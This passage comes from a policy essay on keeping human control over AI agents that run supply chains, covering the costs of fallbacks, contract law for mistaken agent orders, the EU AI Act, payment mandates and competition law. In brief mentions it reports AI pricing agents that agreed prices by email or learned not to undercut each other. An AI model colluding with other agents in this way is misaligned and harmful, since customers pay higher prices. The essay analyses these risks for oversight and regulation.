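| Nobody remembers how to do the work | 2,500,000 | Never worth stopping |

In the bottom row, the company would do better to keep using an agent it knew was faulty while somebody tried to repair it. The manager has the same authority in all three rows. A fallback therefore helps a company even if the agent never breaks down, because staff can act on a suspicion without waiting for proof.

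She may be more reluctant to stop the agent than the calculation alone would make her, because if she stops it and finds no fault, everyone will know she caused the lost sales. The losses from leaving a faulty agent running may instead be spread over months of slightly bad orders.

UNFI is a counterexample, since it took its own systems offline even though this emptied its customers' shelves. Companies can accept serious disruption when they think the alternative is worse. But UNFI was responding to an intruder, which is an obvious emergency. An agent that slowly drops small suppliers or orders 5% too much creates no obvious emergency to prompt a manager to act.

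Stopping the agent may also leave part of the problem in place because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, other people and systems may already have acted on what it did. If a roaster switches off its agent on Wednesday, the coffee the agent bought on Tuesday may already be on a ship, and the exporter's own agent may have ordered more beans to replace it.

### What a fallback would cost

There seem to be no published figures on the cost of keeping a fallback for an AI-run supply chain, but a hypothetical retailer can give a rough idea. It has annual sales of 1 billion and a gross margin of 25%. It pays for three things so that it can manage without its ordering agent.

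| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 20 planners it could otherwise let go, at 80,000 each | 1.6 million |
| Three practice days without the agent, each losing 20% of sales | 0.4 million |
| One extra week of stock, at 15% a year for storage and finance | 2.2 million |
| Total | 4.2 million |

This is 0.4% of sales, or a fifth of the retailer's profit if its profit is 2% of sales. Suppose the agent fails for three weeks, and the retailer loses 20% of its sales in that time with the fallback, roughly as UNFI did, and 80% without it. The fallback then saves about 8.6 million, so it pays for itself only if such a failure happens at least once every two years or so. If one happens every ten years, the retailer spends 42 million to save 8.6 million.

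The planners and practice days are the cheaper part, and they also make it easier to stop a faulty agent early, a benefit the calculation leaves out. But practice has its own risks. Knight tested its disaster recovery plans over a weekend in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using the test data after the market opened on Monday.

Spare capacity is useful after a failure as well as during it. Suppose a warehouse normally ships 100 orders a day but manages only 80 by hand for ten days. If its customers wait, it ends up 200 orders behind. A warehouse that can ship at most 105 orders a day needs 40 days to catch up, while one that can ship 120 needs ten. Companies often use automation to remove this slack because it earns nothing on an ordinary day.

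A fallback also has to be independent of whatever failed. A second copy of the same agent would be cheap, but it would probably make the same mistakes, as Anthropic found when it gave its shopkeeper agent a manager built on the same model. A contract with a second wholesaler is better protection, unless that wholesaler uses the same software or has promised the same spare lorries to other customers.

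Rodríguez García and Ponce recommend that companies build this kind of redundancy into their supply chains. The invented retailer could reasonably refuse, since its expected losses are smaller than the cost. But those losses exclude the harm to a family whose only nearby supermarket is empty, or to a farmer whose milk spoils because nobody collects it. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore build in less redundancy than the people who depend on it would want.

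## Laws and contracts: who can stop an agent and who answers for it

Laws can make companies pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. They can also give particular people the right to stop an agent or undo what it did. But such a right is evidence only of formal control, because the person who holds it may not notice the problem or may be unable to manage without the agent.

### An order for ten times too much

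Suppose a coffee roaster buys 100 sacks a month from an importer, at $250 a sack. One Monday the roaster's agent orders 1,000 sacks, and the importer's agent accepts. Nobody at either company sees the deal until Thursday. The roaster could resell the 900 unwanted sacks for only $200 each, so it will lose $45,000 if it has to take them.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Maine's version, *§9414. Automated transaction*, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The order counts as the roaster's own act, so the roaster has bought 1,000 sacks unless the law lets it undo the mistake.

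Whether a company or person can cancel a mistaken order depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose two companies have agreed on a security procedure, such as having each system repeat quantities back for confirmation. Under the Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error*, a company that followed the procedure can cancel if the other company did not and would have caught the error by following it. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another company's agent can also cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

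The Act leaves other mistakes, including an agent's own decision to order too much, to ordinary contract law. American courts usually let a company out of a contract over its own serious mistake only if it had not accepted the risk, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The importer could argue that a company that lets an agent order unsupervised has accepted the risk.

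UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Such templates can spread widely, since more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

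Under the Model Law, an agent's action belongs to whoever uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not change this. Countries can add an optional rule, Article 8, which stops the importer from relying on the order if two conditions hold:

- the roaster could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order, and
- the importer knew, or should have known, that the roaster did not expect it.

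| How the order for 1,000 sacks came about | US Act | Model Law with Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Software changed 100 to 1,000 in transmission, and the importer skipped an agreed check | The roaster can cancel if it followed the check itself | The roaster can probably cancel, because the importer should have noticed |
| The agent chose 1,000 after years of ordering 100 | The roaster has a fair case under ordinary law | The roaster can probably cancel |
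| The agent chose 1,000 for its first order from this importer | The roaster probably has to pay | The roaster probably has to pay |
| An employee typed an extra zero on an automated order page and could not correct it | The roaster can probably cancel if it acts promptly | Article 8 does not apply, but a separate UN convention covers such slips |

In the United States, a company that replaces a human buyer with an AI agent may lose a right to undo mistaken orders, because that right covers only mistakes made by people.

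In the second row, the outcome depends on what the importer knew, but only its agent saw the order. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Because of a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, automated orders bought ether for some customers from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had not known of such a mistake or set out to exploit one, so B2C2 won.

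That reasoning suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because no programmer decided how the agent would respond to an order for 1,000 sacks. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the question to judges. Article 8 partly avoids the question, because its test is what a reasonable person in the importer's position would have known.

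The roaster might also want the agent's maker to pay. The Model Law leaves such claims to other laws, and software contracts often limit what a vendor owes. The roaster will probably bear much of the loss, which gives it a reason to set limits on its agent. But neither law requires a person to review an order before the agent sends it, and the Model Law prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it.

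### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Makers must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Another article requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

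This comes close to meeting the intervention test, although reviewers who can stop a system may still miss its errors. Article 14 does little to ensure reversibility, because it does not require companies to keep anyone who could do the work without the system.

The Act also covers few supply-chain decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that, apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its purpose appears on a fixed list. Ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and choosing shipping routes are not on it.

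| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking shop or warehouse workers by punctuality and ratings, then giving the best shifts to those at the top | Yes |
| Assigning work by availability or possession of a forklift permit | No |
| Tracking parcels and alerting only the employee in charge | No |
| Judging the creditworthiness of a person from personal finances | Yes |
| Judging the creditworthiness of a company from its accounts | No |
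| Detecting anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about load or shutdown | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |

A retailer's scheduling agent can therefore fall under Article 14 while the agent that decides what the same workers will unload does not. This distinction suits a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it is much less suitable for controlling production.

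The rules for critical infrastructure are narrow too. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk only if it directly protects people or property, works in a listed sector and belongs to an operator that a government has designated as critical. Systems that only reduce costs or improve efficiency do not qualify. The listed sectors are digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. Food is not listed, so an ordering agent that left thousands of shops without food would not be high-risk under these rules. A separate EU directive on critical entities does cover large food wholesalers.

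Having a person approve its decisions does not take a system off the list. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that the system's actual influence on employment decisions matters more than who formally makes them. By the same principle, ordering agents stay off the list even if no person supervises them. The European Commission would assess linked agents as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting its worker-ranking system into several smaller agents.

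The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates in early December 2026. The classification guidelines were still a draft in November.

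Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts using a scheduling agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without complying. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Since companies update AI agents often, the reach of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

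Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. For supply chains, the list of high-risk systems seems to me the bigger problem, because most ordering agents would remain outside it even if the duties applied tomorrow.

### Singapore's advice to companies

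Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a broader but weaker approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), which is voluntary and covers agents in any industry. The framework recommends that companies decide in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and require human approval at important points, such as before a payment or an irreversible action. It also recommends checking whether human oversight works, which many approval rules do not require.

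The framework recommends training so that staff keep the basic skills they can lose when agents take over entry-level work. A company needs those skills to take work back from its agents. But the framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore this advice, and those most eager to cut staff have the least reason to follow it.

### When agents raise prices together

Competition law protects customers who have no contract with the agents that set their prices. In the United States and the EU, the main ban on price-fixing covers agreements and similar coordination between companies. If two companies' agents email each other and agree on a price, as the simulated vending machines did, the companies could not easily blame the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing program to an employee under the company's control. Under UNCITRAL's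 Model Law, too, using an automated system does not excuse anyone for breaking another law.

The law does much less to restrain agents that learn separately not to undercut each other. High prices without any agreement are generally legal, so customers could pay more, as German drivers apparently did, without anyone breaking the law. A regulator could ban the high prices themselves, but it would have to decide what the competitive price should have been, and it might punish a company for raising prices when its costs rose.

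Shared pricing software falls between these cases. In 2025, a US appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not broken the law merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Later that year, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop its software from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. Since January 2026, California has banned companies from coercing others to adopt prices that a shared algorithm recommends. These rules serve direction by helping to keep prices responsive to customers who can shop elsewhere. But they target shared data and coercion, so two independent agents could still reach the same high price.

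### Limits written into payments and contracts

Companies can limit what their agents spend without waiting for legislation. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, shared technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The user can sign for a particular basket of goods, or sign conditions in advance and let the agent buy while she is away.

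The roaster's head of buying could write a mandate like this:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Goods | Green coffee |
| Sellers | Three named importers |
| Largest single order | $30,000 |
| Total for the month | $30,000 |
| Expiry | The last day of the month |

A simplified version of the process shows what the mandate can do. Real systems may handle cancellation differently.

1. The head of buying signs the mandate with a secret key on her own device. If the agent or anyone else later changes a limit, the signature no longer matches the text.
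2. The agent sends the mandate with an order for 100 sacks, which costs $25,000.
3. The payment provider checks the signature, seller, expiry date, order size and monthly total, then pays.
4. If the agent orders 1,000 sacks for $250,000, the payment provider refuses.
5. To revoke the mandate, the head of buying adds its number to a list of cancelled mandates. The payment provider consults the list before every payment, so the agent can no longer spend money even if it keeps trying.

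Somebody has to track the monthly total, because if each importer checked only its own order, the agent could buy $25,000 of coffee from each of the three. Revocation comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone through. The mandate would also allow the agent to buy 100 sacks of bad coffee.

Blocking a payment does not necessarily cancel the contract. If the importer sells on credit, its agent could accept the order for 1,000 sacks and send the invoice a month later. The roaster might then owe $250,000 that its payment system blocks. But if the importer's agent received the mandate with the order, the roaster would have strong evidence that the importer should have known about the mistake. A limit protects the buyer better when the seller can see it, although seeing it can also encourage the seller to ask for more.

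The roaster could close this gap in its contract with the importer. For example, the two companies could agree that no order above $30,000 is binding until a named employee confirms it, and that either company can suspend automated ordering at an hour's notice. They could also agree to keep logs of what each agent received and sent. Such agreements generally override UNCITRAL's default rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

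Approval thresholds and suspension clauses let people intervene, but their usefulness depends on the people who apply them. A small importer may also have to accept whatever terms a large retailer offers.

### Rules for an economy of agents

Private limits protect the companies that agree to them. They do little about agents that crowd into the same market or all depend on one supplier, so some researchers have proposed rules for the whole economy.

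*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving individual AI systems identifiers linked to information about them. If an unknown agent placed and cancelled thousands of orders, an importer could find out whom to contact to have it shut down, though this would only help if someone answered. The identifier would not change the agent's goals. It could also reduce privacy, because a record linking every agent to its owner could reveal what people and companies buy. Dishonest users would have a reason to avoid registering, so sellers would have to refuse all unidentified agents, including some harmless ones.

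*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how far to separate agents' markets from the human economy. The researchers expect few barriers between the two by default, so a crash among agents could spread quickly to people. If the markets were more separate, agents might trade in their own currency, with limits on how much could be converted to ordinary money. If something went wrong, a regulator could pause conversions while people found the cause.

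Keeping the agents in a closed market would help people intervene, but the coffee they bargain over still has to reach a real shop. If the barrier delays every order by a day, stock may run short, but if it lets orders through at once, mistakes will get through too. Separation seems more practical for new kinds of trading between agents than for restocking supermarkets.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of the special currency to bid with. This would help with direction, because a poor person's wishes would count as much as a rich person's in that market. The coffee farmer's AI delegate, which otherwise has nothing to bargain with, would have currency to bid. But the benefit would depend on what the currency could buy. Companies that own scarce goods might refuse to sell them for it, and if people could trade the currency for dollars, the rich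 could buy more.

Limits on concentration would support reversibility and, where they preserve a choice of suppliers, direction. If one system ran 60% of grocery distribution and failed, the other distributors would have to increase their deliveries by 150% to replace it. If no system could run more than 25%, they would have to increase deliveries by at most a third, which is still difficult but much more realistic. The limit would have to apply to the underlying AI model too, because four systems built on the same model could fail together.

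The main objection to limiting ownership is that large systems coordinate better, as both the café model and the Beer Game experiments suggest. A limit might therefore raise costs in ordinary weeks in exchange for protection in rare bad ones. Requiring systems to share data in a common format could recover some of the lost coordination, but it might also help competitors keep prices high.

Mandatory fallback plans most directly address whether a company can go back to working without its agents, and the EU already requires something similar in finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. A similar rule could require large food distributors to show that they can deliver basic goods for two weeks without their ordering agents.

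Retailers could fairly object that a fallback takes a large share of their profit, and shoppers could end up paying much of the cost. Requiring every café to have a fallback would be wasteful, since a café can write its orders on paper. The case for requiring one is much stronger for a wholesaler that supplies thousands of shops. The regulator would also have to watch the wholesaler run without its agent for a few days, because a written plan does not show that anyone still knows how to do the work.
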